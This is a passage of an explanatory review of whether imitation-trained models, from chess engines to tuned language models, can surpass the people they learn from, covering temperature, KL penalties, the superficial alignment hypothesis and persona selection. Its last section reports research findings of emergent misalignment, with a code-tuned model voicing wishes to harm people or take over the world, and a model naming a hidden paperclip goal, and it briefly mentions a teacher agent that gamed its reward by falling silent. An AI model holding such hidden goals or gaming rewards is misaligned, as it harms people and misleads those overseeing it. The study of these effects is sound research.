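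At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. For the 1000 model, that is 500 points above the strongest player it had learned from, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 95%. The improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose only from 23% to 30%.

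The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its sources at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Consistent with this, they found less variety in the moves of the 1500-capped games, though they could measure it only in positions that many games share, mostly openings. Less variety matters because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. Zhang and colleagues say their result gives no evidence of a model finding solutions beyond a human expert.

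In 2025, Abreu and colleagues reproduced the effect with invented facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on what these experts wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. The simulated experts were designed to make errors independently, which real people often don't do.

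Self-sharpening, which fine-tunes a model with its own log-probabilities as the reward, builds into the weights the same change that lowering the temperature makes during sampling. It could therefore make a chess imitator stronger than the weak players it copies, and it should stop helping at the same point as lowering the temperature does.

### Copying one player's style

The Maia chess models, introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), imitate human players by predicting the move a person made instead of the best move. They share the network design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, but they don't look ahead. There are nine versions, for player ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each is best at predicting the moves of players near its own level.

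*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned a separate copy of the 1900 version of Maia for each of 400 Lichess players with at least 20,000 games. The tuned copies predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the best-fitting untuned Maia. For players with 40,000 games, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.0%, but for players with only 1,000 games it fell from 52.7% to 49.7%, probably because the model overfitted.

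A difference of a few percentage points in prediction accuracy was enough to identify players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues took 100 games by an unnamed player and checked which of the 400 copies predicted the moves best. It was that player's copy 98% of the time, and 99% when they used only the blunders. The mistakes a person makes are evidently a large part of that person's style.

It is harder to tell whether tuning changed playing strength, because the study measured how well the copies predicted moves, not how many games they won. However, all the copies started from a model of 1900-rated players, and half the targets were rated below about 1740. The copies also predicted both blunders and good moves better than untuned Maia did. Tuning therefore probably moved each copy towards its target's level, which for most of these players was lower than the starting model's.

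Carlson separated style from strength more directly. He started from Maia-3, a later model that takes both players' ratings as an input, and added a stage that rescores its suggested moves. He then froze everything and trained only a list of 32 numbers for each player. Because Maia-3 already received the rating, encoding it again in those numbers would have done little to improve predictions. The numbers improved the prediction of individual players' moves but explained only 12% to 16% of the differences in the players' ratings. This is one researcher's preprint, and its design makes such a result more likely, but it shows that much of what makes a chess player recognisable can vary while strength stays roughly fixed.

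Champions have been harder to copy. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) tuned Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3, to 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Fischer and Kasparov. Accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. They also measured style by comparing the kinds of moves two players make, with 0 meaning identical. The model's average distance from the champion fell from 0.159 to 0.141. Two sets of games by the same champion differ by about 0.046, so tuning closed about a sixth of the gap between the model and that level.

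*CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that follows style instructions in ordinary language. It reports that attempts to fine-tune copies of the model to 14 individual players "mostly failed". The researchers think the method would need far more games by each player than exist online. For the ten players still active, a single model prompted with the player's name matched 54.6% of moves, nearly as many as the fine-tuned copies (55.5%).

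### Where imitation falls short of the best players

Models of elite players are hard to bring up to the level of the people they imitate, which is the opposite of the problem with Zhang's models of beginners. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) trained models of eight leading grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen, and had them play one another. One of his methods captured the players' opening preferences well. The correct matching of models to players, out of 40,320 possible, gave the closest fit to the openings in the players' real games. The same method did little to make the mix of wins, draws and losses more realistic.

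Hanna's model learned its style from the players' own games, but he needed the chess engine Stockfish to supply some of the strength by discouraging weak moves. His program takes the model's five most likely moves and divides each move's weight by about 7.4 for every pawn's worth of advantage it loses. This is the KL-penalised optimum again, restricted to five candidates, with the lost advantage, measured in pawns, as a negative reward and β = 0.5.

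When Carlson gave his system Stockfish's scores for the moves that Maia-3 suggested, its prediction loss for players rated above 3000 fell by 22%. Adding more games by strong players, without the engine's scores, had improved predictions by only about half a percent. The scores helped most where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the human had played something else. Strong players calculate a few moves ahead before choosing, and a network that doesn't search ahead apparently can't fully reproduce the results of that calculation.

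### Recovering strength from a weak persona

A chess model with a rating input can be set to imitate players of different strengths. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes one such model, Allie, which learns one signal for a 500-rated player and another for a 3000-rated player, then mixes the two. An equal mix represents a player rated 1750. This raises the question of whether the network has less chess knowledge at a low setting or only uses less of the knowledge it has.

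Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested this on Maia-2. They collected over a million positions in which the model blunders at its lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. Using the network's activations, simple classifiers could identify 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece was under threat, with about 96% accuracy regardless of the rating setting.

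Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which holds 8.2% of the weights, to output the best move at every setting. On positions held back from training, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 82.8% for ratings below 1200, but only from 89.4% to 91.2% for ratings from 1800 to 1999. Even a final layer trained only at the highest setting reached 80.0% when used below 1200, so the model already had most of its high-setting knowledge when it was imitating weak players.

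This is good evidence that a network can represent a position well and still predict a novice's mistake, as the idea of one general reasoner behind many personas would suggest. But it can't show more than elicitation, because the training answers were moves that Maia-2 already found at its highest setting, so the tuned layer had no better moves to learn from. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate layer for each kind of position, and these layers mostly did worse than the original model on other kinds. The researchers don't claim that language models work the same way.

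### Adding a reward

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is the best-known case of adding a reward to an imitator. Its developers first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players. They then had it play against earlier versions of itself, reinforcing the moves that led to wins. The reinforced network beat the imitator in most of their games when neither looked ahead. But the complete program, which did look ahead, worked better when the imitator suggested moves than when the reinforced network did. The developers thought this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, whereas the reinforced network concentrated on a single best one.

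OpenAI followed the same order of training in Minecraft, an open-world game in which players gather materials and craft tools. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a model that first learned by imitating videos of human play, 70,000 hours of them according to *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a later study of the tuned agent. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model on videos of the early game and finally used reinforcement learning to train it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world, which requires a long sequence of other items first.

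After this training, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts, found diamonds in almost 20% and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. OpenAI describes this as human-level performance at obtaining the items, so the reward phase raised an imitator to roughly human level on a hard task, but not far above it.

Reinforcement learning worked much less well when OpenAI skipped the early-game videos. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports the researchers' explanation that the broad imitator rarely crafted anything, so it could not learn even the steps that lead to a pickaxe. The early-game videos supplied the missing examples of crafting.

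A KL penalty towards the imitator was also important for preserving skills, though not for keeping the agent human-like. Skills needed late in the chain earn no reward at first, and training can erase them before they become useful. Without the penalty, progress stopped after 100,000 attempts. *GROOT* (2023) found that, even with the penalty, the reward-tuned agent had lost most of its abilities outside diamond mining, and that the version tuned only on early-game videos explored better.

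### Strength with a human anchor

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who all move at once and need allies to win. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from the moves. An agent that learns only by playing copies of itself can become strong at chess, but in Diplomacy it may develop habits that human partners don't expect. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere therefore looked for ways to make agents stronger while keeping their play close to that of humans.

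The method in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) starts with a human-imitating model that proposes up to 30 likely moves for each player. A search then looks one turn ahead and picks moves that raise the expected score, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitator. At one setting of the penalty, the agent predicted human moves in 226 human games as accurately as the imitator did, and it scored much higher than the imitator in 700 games against it. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, the agent was still stronger and more human-like than one that searched with no penalty.

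An agent can play much better and still be equally good at predicting people. This is probably because people's usual moves are mostly reasonable, so an agent can drop the occasional bad one without becoming much worse at guessing what they will do. The imitator also supplied all the candidate moves, so the search was choosing better among moves a person might plausibly have made.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built the same kind of penalty into reinforcement learning. Two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo. This result is stronger than the Minecraft one because the agents outscored experienced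 people in a game that depends on working with people. But the tournament wasn't limited to top players, and it doesn't isolate the effect of training because the agents also planned ahead during play.

These results look much better than those of Cohen and colleagues, who used a similar penalty and ended up with a silent teacher. The reward probably explains the difference. The teacher's reward was a program's estimate of whether a student sounded happy. In Diplomacy, the reward was the game's actual score, which was also the real goal, so there was no gap between the two for the agent to exploit.

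### Language models that learn chess

General language models have much less chess knowledge than Maia does. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues trained three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 19,000 positions from chess puzzles. The models reasoned in words before naming a move. One version of the reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The other version gave partial credit based on a separate chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the move.

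Partial credit generally worked better than the all-or-nothing reward, which failed completely for two of the three models. But every model levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of puzzles, whereas a player rated 1800 solves around two thirds. The quality of the reward can't explain this plateau, because the network that supplied the partial credit solves 95% of puzzles. Fine-tuning first on a thousand examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model produced fuller explanations but no better results.

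Hwang and colleagues think that the models didn't understand chess well enough to begin with. Given a position and up to five moves, none could write down the resulting position even once. Asked which of two moves was better, the instruction-tuned versions were right only 52% to 54% of the time. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports the same plateau in another model. Reinforcement learning made that model more careful, reducing its illegal moves and stopping it from announcing checkmates that weren't there, but didn't make it much better at choosing moves.

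The plateau is not a limit on language models in general. A model called Queen, in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), rose from a rating of 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of search distillation, in which a model learns from the results of a search. One round lowered its rating by about 100 points, and all the others raised it. The final rating, based on 32 games against engines, was over 450 points higher than the next-best tested model's, a version of Google's Gemini. On Lichess, a 2500 rating is better than 99.6% of players, though top professionals reach about 3000.

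Queen's success fits Hwang's diagnosis. Queen was already a competent player, rated 1782, so it had some skill to build on, and each round supplied better moves to learn from instead of only scoring the moves it tried. The two projects used different models and data, so comparing them can't show how much each advantage contributed.

### Why conversation is harder

Games offer exact rewards and nearly unlimited practice. A chess game ends in an undisputed result, and the next one can start immediately. According to *Interpretability in Action*, the reinforcement phase in Minecraft took more than 230,000 hours of game time, or about 26 years of continuous play. Nobody could rate that much conversation by hand. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job may not find out for years if the advice was good, and can't go back and try the other choice. Developers therefore have to train on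 scores from raters or a reward model, which reintroduces the errors and shared biases that a game's final result avoids.

The benefit of averaging over many people also carries over only partly from chess to language. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to reading questions about Wikipedia passages. Like chess positions, these questions have right answers that people miss in different ways. But a wedding speech has no right answer, and the version most people would write is unlikely to be the best.

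Maia-3 could separate a player's style from their strength because chess players have ratings, and the model received each player's rating as a separate number. Forum posts don't come with a rating of the writer's competence, so a language model tuned to copy a writer's manner has to infer that competence from the same text, and may well copy it too.

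## Experiments on instruction tuning and preference tuning

A chess rating shows directly whether tuning has made a model stronger. Chatbots have no comparable rating, so researchers compare what a model can do before and after tuning, or try to get the same behaviour without tuning. Many of these experiments bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which claims that instruction tuning and preference tuning mainly change how a model presents abilities it already had. If the claim is right, such tuning can't take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The tuned model might still be above the human level, because a base model that has pooled the knowledge of many writers may already have abilities that no single person has.

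### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) stated the hypothesis that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, its term for both instruction tuning and preference tuning, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Under this hypothesis, a base model can already write exam papers, forum quarrels and helpful answers, and tuning teaches it to stick to the helpful answers. If this is all that tuning teaches, a small number of examples should be enough.

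"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites where people answer questions, explain how to do things or write short stories. The researchers wrote another 200 in the tone of a helpful assistant and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer it to a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples.

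LIMA could hold conversations of more than one exchange, although its fine-tuning set contained none. Adding 30 example dialogues made it much better at this. Thirty dialogues are hardly enough to teach a network how conversation works, so it had probably learned that from pre-training.

The examples were selected for quality. An answer from Stack Exchange, for instance, had to be the top answer to its question and have a score of at least 10. In a separate test on a smaller model, filtering answers for quality and style raised the average helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind had little effect. LIMA was therefore still imitating people, but a more helpful group than internet users as a whole. As with the bookkeeper and the schoolchild, a better choice of whom to imitate can improve a model's answers without adding new ability.

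### Prompts in place of tuning

If tuning only selects one of a base model's existing ways of writing, a suitable prompt should be able to select it too. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of tokens. They had Llama 2 Chat, Meta's tuned version of Llama 2, answer 1,000 queries. For each token of each answer, they gave the base model the query and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. The base model ranked 77.7% of these tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Many of the others were words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and the models differed most at the start of an answer. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

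These percentages don't show that the base model would have given the same answers on its own. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would fall outside its top three, and their low probabilities multiply, as in the example of the 200-token proof. The base model might still give an equally good answer in other words, but we can only find out by letting it write the whole answer.

Lin and colleagues did this with a 671-word prompt they call URIAL, which describes a helpful and honest assistant and then gives three example exchanges. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored their safety. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the official instruction-tuned version. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4.74 with the prompt, and its tuned version scored 4.67. For the weaker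 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the tuned version scored slightly higher, at 4.47 against 4.33 for the base model with the prompt. Without the description and examples, that base model scored only 2.90.

So a page of text can turn a good base model into a passable assistant. But the open models, with or without URIAL, remained weaker than OpenAI's at maths and coding, and Lin and colleagues think tuning may still be necessary for such tasks. This exception matters more to the imitation ceiling than the average scores do, because a polite tone can't make up for a wrong answer.

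Tuning sometimes made a model perform worse. When asked if Facebook had changed its corporate name, base Mistral with the prompt correctly gave the new name, while the tuned version answered that it had not changed. Lin and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which one instruction-tuning dataset cut a Llama model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 36.9 to 2.8. They interpret such losses as forgetting, although a model can also score lower because it has picked up a bad habit, such as answering without working through the problem.

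Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, set a stricter test by trying to make a base model reproduce a tuned model's particular answers. They used open-ended questions, such as how to manage one's time better, and measured similarity by the proportion of distinct word stems that two answers shared. Two answers by Llama 2 Chat to the same question shared 34% on average in one set of questions and 36% in the other. With the most effective prompts, the closest of five answers from the base model shared 33% with the tuned model's answer in the first set and 31% in the second. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning captures the useful part of what the base model does but doesn't extend it. They attribute most of the accompanying loss of variety to tuning, which removes poor responses and merges good ones.

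However, the most effective prompts included a GPT-4 summary of the tuned model's own answer to the question, so the base model received much of the content in advance. It could evidently write the answer once it knew roughly what to say, but that isn't evidence that it would have chosen the same points unaided. The comparison also favored the base model, because it set the best of that model's five attempts against an average pair of tuned answers. Because the questions have no single right answer, the similarity scores don't measure whether either model was correct.

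### Copying a stronger model

A model tuned on a stronger model's output could pick up that model's manner, its knowledge or both. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. They fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the largest tuned model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

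The tuned model closely imitated ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time and the tuned model 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. But on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, tuning lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. More of the same training data didn't close the gap. Starting from a larger base model helped much more.

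Factual accuracy did improve when Gudibande and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same base model on 6,000 examples that ChatGPT had written to resemble Natural Questions, rising from 20% to 27%. Six thousand examples could hardly cover all the facts in the test, so most of the gain probably came from learning how to retrieve and state facts the model already had. The researchers describe fine-tuning as a way to train a model to extract its own knowledge, and they warn that training it on answers it doesn't know may teach it to guess.

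The crowd workers mistook a confident manner for accuracy, and GPT-4 showed the same pattern when Gudibande and colleagues used it as a judge. This is a problem for the earlier experiments too, because LIMA's results depended on crowd workers and URIAL's on GPT-4. Their high scores are good evidence that a few examples or a prompt can produce the manner of an assistant, but much weaker evidence that the resulting models were as capable as the ones whose scores they matched.

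Preference tuning would pass this bias on to the model. But where raters can judge the work easily, the tuning has produced summaries that they preferred to summaries written by people.

### Reasoning keeps improving with more data

If tuning teaches only format, performance should level off after a small number of examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that format did level off but reasoning didn't. Examining errors on maths problems and on questions that require combining several facts, they found that improvements in style and formatting were complete after about 100 examples. Accuracy kept rising with more data, across model families and sizes, approximately as

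*P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*)

where *P* is the score, *D* is the number of tuning examples and *b* is a constant fitted to the results. If *b* were 10, for example, ten times as much data would raise the score by about 26%.

This is a good reason not to judge tuning by which response people prefer, since someone comparing two well-formatted answers may not notice that only one reasons correctly. It is also strong evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a thousand examples achieve everything tuning can. But we can't tell from a rising score where the improvement came from, because sharpening could keep raising first-attempt accuracy for a long time without enabling the model to solve anything new.

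Raghavendra and colleagues give a clearer example of fine-tuning adding something new. They found that post-training a model for reasoning could help it learn facts from after its pre-training data ended. The base model can't have learned these facts, because nobody had written about them yet. Fine-tuning on them therefore extends the model's knowledge, but raises the model only to the level of someone who has read the news.

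The order of training also seems to matter. Raghavendra, in *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, argues that reinforcement learning makes better use of each sample when it starts from an instruction-tuned model. On this account, the model already has the right style, so the reward can go towards improving its reasoning rather than its style, and it incurs less of the KL penalty because it doesn't have to move as far from its starting point.

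### What the output layer can't recover

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of a tuned model's improvement is a matter of style. The layers of a language model turn the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*, and a final output layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* to score every possible next token. They froze the earlier layers of the base Llama 2 model and trained only a correction to *W* to match the predictions of Llama 2 Chat as closely as possible. The correction can change which token the model chooses, but not how the earlier layers process a given text. They define whatever the correction recovers as superficial knowledge.

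The table gives their percentage scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are both true and informative.

| Test and model size | Base | URIAL prompt | Tuned on LIMA's examples | Output layer only | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K, 13B | 6.6 | 17.7 | 11.4 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34 | 41 | 42 | 66 | 68 |
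| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23 | 50 | 51 | 55 | 71 |

On average, changing the output layer recovered 58% of the improvement in maths and 78% in truthfulness. It also eliminated unsafe and toxic responses in the tests, as full tuning did. Learning to refuse harmful requests may be an especially shallow change. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* proposes that safety tuning mostly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it.

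One of the maths problems illustrates the remaining gap. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model just added the three prices and answered $203. The new output layer led it to work step by step and find the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but it then gave their sum as $894. Llama 2 Chat gave the correct total, $694.

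That wrong digit also shows a weakness in counting shifted tokens, the method Lin and colleagues used. When Chen, Perin and colleagues gave the base model the working that Llama 2 Chat had written up to that point, it still assigned a higher probability to 8 than to 6 as the first digit of the total. A count of shifted tokens gives this difference no more weight than a change from "The" to "Therefore".

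Chen, Perin and colleagues conclude that tuning also improves a model's ability to reason and to combine information from its context. Their results support this for Llama 2, since neither a prompt nor LIMA's examples came close to the full gain in maths. But Llama 2 Chat had gone through both instruction tuning and preference tuning, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. The results also don't show that every gain a new output layer failed to produce was a new ability. A prompt changes the activations in every layer without changing any weights, so the network may already have an ability that a new output layer can't bring out.

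### Measuring tuning by the length of a program

Whether these results count against the hypothesis depends on what it means for a base model to already have an ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes an exact definition based on how much information someone must add to the model. A trained chef needs one sentence of instruction to cook eggs the way a customer likes them, while someone who has never cooked needs several pages. The difference in length measures how much the chef already knew.

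A task *T*, in their definition, consists of a range of inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

C(*T*_δ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ δ }

The complexity given a model with weights θ is the same minimum, except that the program may use the model without its weights counting towards the length:

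C(*T*_δ | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P* with θ) ≥ δ }

The first quantity minus the second is the information the model contains about the task at that score. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, many useful tasks need a long program without the base model but only a short one with it.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote working programs and measured their lengths, which gives an upper limit on the true complexity. They counted the bits in each Python script and any accompanying data, but not the standard software libraries. Some programs gave the model a prompt, others fine-tuned it on stored examples, and others added a small set of trained weights.

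They compressed the stored text using the model itself, so a token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a 50% chance takes one bit, and one with a 1% chance takes about 6.6. Examples that the model predicts well therefore add very little to the length.

### A few hundred bytes

The experiments used three open base models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). For most tests, the researchers used each model as it was at the end of its first training stage. This avoids much of the difficulty with recent base models, because developers add instruction data and reasoning traces later, in midtraining.

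Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs were prompting programs, whose script takes up 3,704 bits. If this was one of them, it was mostly overhead, and the compressed prompt took only about 80 bytes. In translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of how closely the wording matches a reference translation.

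Programs this short can't contain the answers. If the base model gave each correct answer a probability of one in ten thousand, identifying one would take log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits. Doing this separately for a thousand questions would take about 13,000 bits, three times the length of the program. The program must instead change how the model approaches all the questions, perhaps by getting it to work step by step and give its answer in the expected form. The base model already had the rest of what it needed to solve the problems.

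To check that the ability came from pre-training, Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to networks with random weights. Their best program for an untrained Olmo3-7B solved 1.1% of GSM8K problems, against 67.6% for the pre-trained one. On IFEval, which checks whether a response follows rules such as using only lower case, the best score was 26.6% for the untrained model and 68.5% for the pre-trained one. A model can follow some of these rules by accident. The largest programs contained a full dataset of 395,000 maths examples or a complete new set of weights, so even extensive task-specific training couldn't make up for the lack of pre-training.

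Post-training raised the best score that SmolLM3 could reach on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, and on IFEval from 49.6% to 70.5%. It also let the models reach high scores with a much shorter program. On GSM8K, the pre-trained SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score, and the pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed one of 5 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits changed the scores very little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training surfacing what the model had already learned.

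### Replies to the objections

Raghavendra and colleagues had objected that accuracy keeps rising with more data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the length of the shortest program depends on the target score, so higher scores may need much more information. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a 545-byte program and 78.4% with one of about 150 kilobytes. Even their largest programs didn't do substantially better. Most of the improvement therefore takes very little information, though the last few points may take far more.

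This reconciles the two sets of results but makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The researchers don't say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for tuning to count as superficial, because they see no principled place to draw the line. The useful result is the whole curve of score against length, which readers can judge by their own standard of what is superficial.

They reply to Chen, Perin and colleagues that there is no reason why a model's existing knowledge should have to be available to a change in its output layer alone. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate, and other methods did much better. This convincingly answers the claim that whatever the output layer can't recover must be new. But it doesn't explain the improvement in Llama 2 Chat, because the test used a different, newer base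 model. The URIAL prompt barely helped the smaller Llama 2 with maths, and neither team found a short program that recovered all of Llama 2 Chat's gain.

### What a short program implies

The measured lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. The short programs already found prove that the base models need only a few hundred bytes to do well on some tasks. It is less certain that post-training shrank the shortest possible program by as much as the measurements suggest, because there may be a short program for the pre-trained SmolLM3 that nobody has found.

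The rise from 58.4% to 82.8% is also harder to interpret than the drop in program length. No program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried got the pre-trained SmolLM3 above 58.4%, so on this evidence post-training did more than make an existing score easier to reach. But the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which they acknowledge could explain part of the effect. If the comparison also started from the end of the first training stage, it includes SmolLM3's midtraining, which used 3.2 trillion tokens. Some of the 24-point gain may therefore have come from something closer to further pre-training than to learning a format.

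It would also be a mistake to conclude that post-training itself adds only a few kilobytes. SmolLM3's post-training data came to 37.5 billion tokens. The short programs measure what someone still has to add after that training, not how much the training put in. (Other researchers have adapted models by changing very few weights, but that too measures the size of a change and not what it achieves.)

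Program length also doesn't measure running time. A few lines of code can try every possible formal proof in turn and will eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one, though this might take longer than the age of the universe. Measured by program length, finding proofs is a simple task even without a model. The rules of chess and a procedure for learning by self-play also fit into a fairly short program, and AlphaZero used such a procedure to become stronger than any human player. So even if tuning adds very little information, it could still lift a model above the human level, provided that the information includes a good way to score answers and is combined with enough computation.

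The tasks in these experiments couldn't have shown whether tuning can take a model beyond what people can do. A careful adult can solve the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K and write a paragraph without commas. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches an existing one, so a more elegant translation could score lower. The results are still good evidence that a pre-trained model can already do much of this work and that tuning makes it do so reliably.

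## Experiments that change character and style

Instruction tuning and preference tuning are meant to produce useful answers, and any change in the assistant's character is mostly a by-product. Some researchers have changed the character on purpose and measured the effect on the model's abilities. Because a simulated character has its own level of competence, making a model kinder or more devious could also change its scores on ability tests.

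### Fine-tuning as evidence about a character

The persona selection model predicts the effect of a training example from what the example suggests about the assistant. When the data pair a request *x* with a response *y*, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would say *y* in reply to *x*. They predict that training will make the assistant more like that character. In the strictest version of this idea, which they think goes somewhat too far, fine-tuning works like Bayes's rule. If P(*c*) is the probability that the assistant is character *c* before training, then after one example

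P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*c*) × P(*y* | *x*, *c*)

Characters who would probably have given that response gain probability, and the others lose it.

The strict version implies a ceiling of its own. If the tuned model answers a new question by averaging over the characters that are still plausible, then, as in the original ceiling proof, its expected score can't exceed that of the best character the network can simulate. That character needn't resemble any real person and might know more than anyone alive, so the ceiling could be above the human level. But pre-training would have set that ceiling, and tuning could only move the model towards it.

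Much of the evidence comes from training that changed more than it seemed to target. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. In a better-known 2025 experiment by Betley and others, a model trained to write code with security holes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to the persona selection model, both results occur because a person who shows the trained behavior is more likely than others to show the untrained one.

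A follow-up known as inoculation prompting is more persuasive because it changes what the examples imply without changing the responses. Researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but altered the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code. Writing it on request suggests obedience rather than malice, and the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned.

Models also describe themselves in ways that developers are unlikely to have trained them to. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, the standard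 example in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded that goal, so the model probably learned it from the stories.

### Doubts about the persona selection model

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. At one end, the network has its own goals and plays the assistant as an actor plays Hamlet. At the other, the network only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated character. In between, a simple mechanism learned in post-training might determine which character appears.

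An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that post-training also changes how a model writes the user's lines. They wrote a user's message proposing to flip a coin, with a harmless probability problem if it landed heads and a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence announcing the result, it gave heads 88% of the time and tails 1%, while its base model usually treated the two as about equally likely. Perhaps the assistant's preferences affect every character the network simulates, or perhaps the network itself has acquired preferences. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles which explanation is right.

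The theory also allows for post-training to teach new abilities. For example, it has to teach the format that Anthropic's models use to call external tools, because no character in the pre-training data knows it. Marks and colleagues cite evidence both for and against the view that post-training only elicits abilities the model already has. In one study, models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that are uncommon in pre-training data, but in another, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training would make the elicitation view less accurate.

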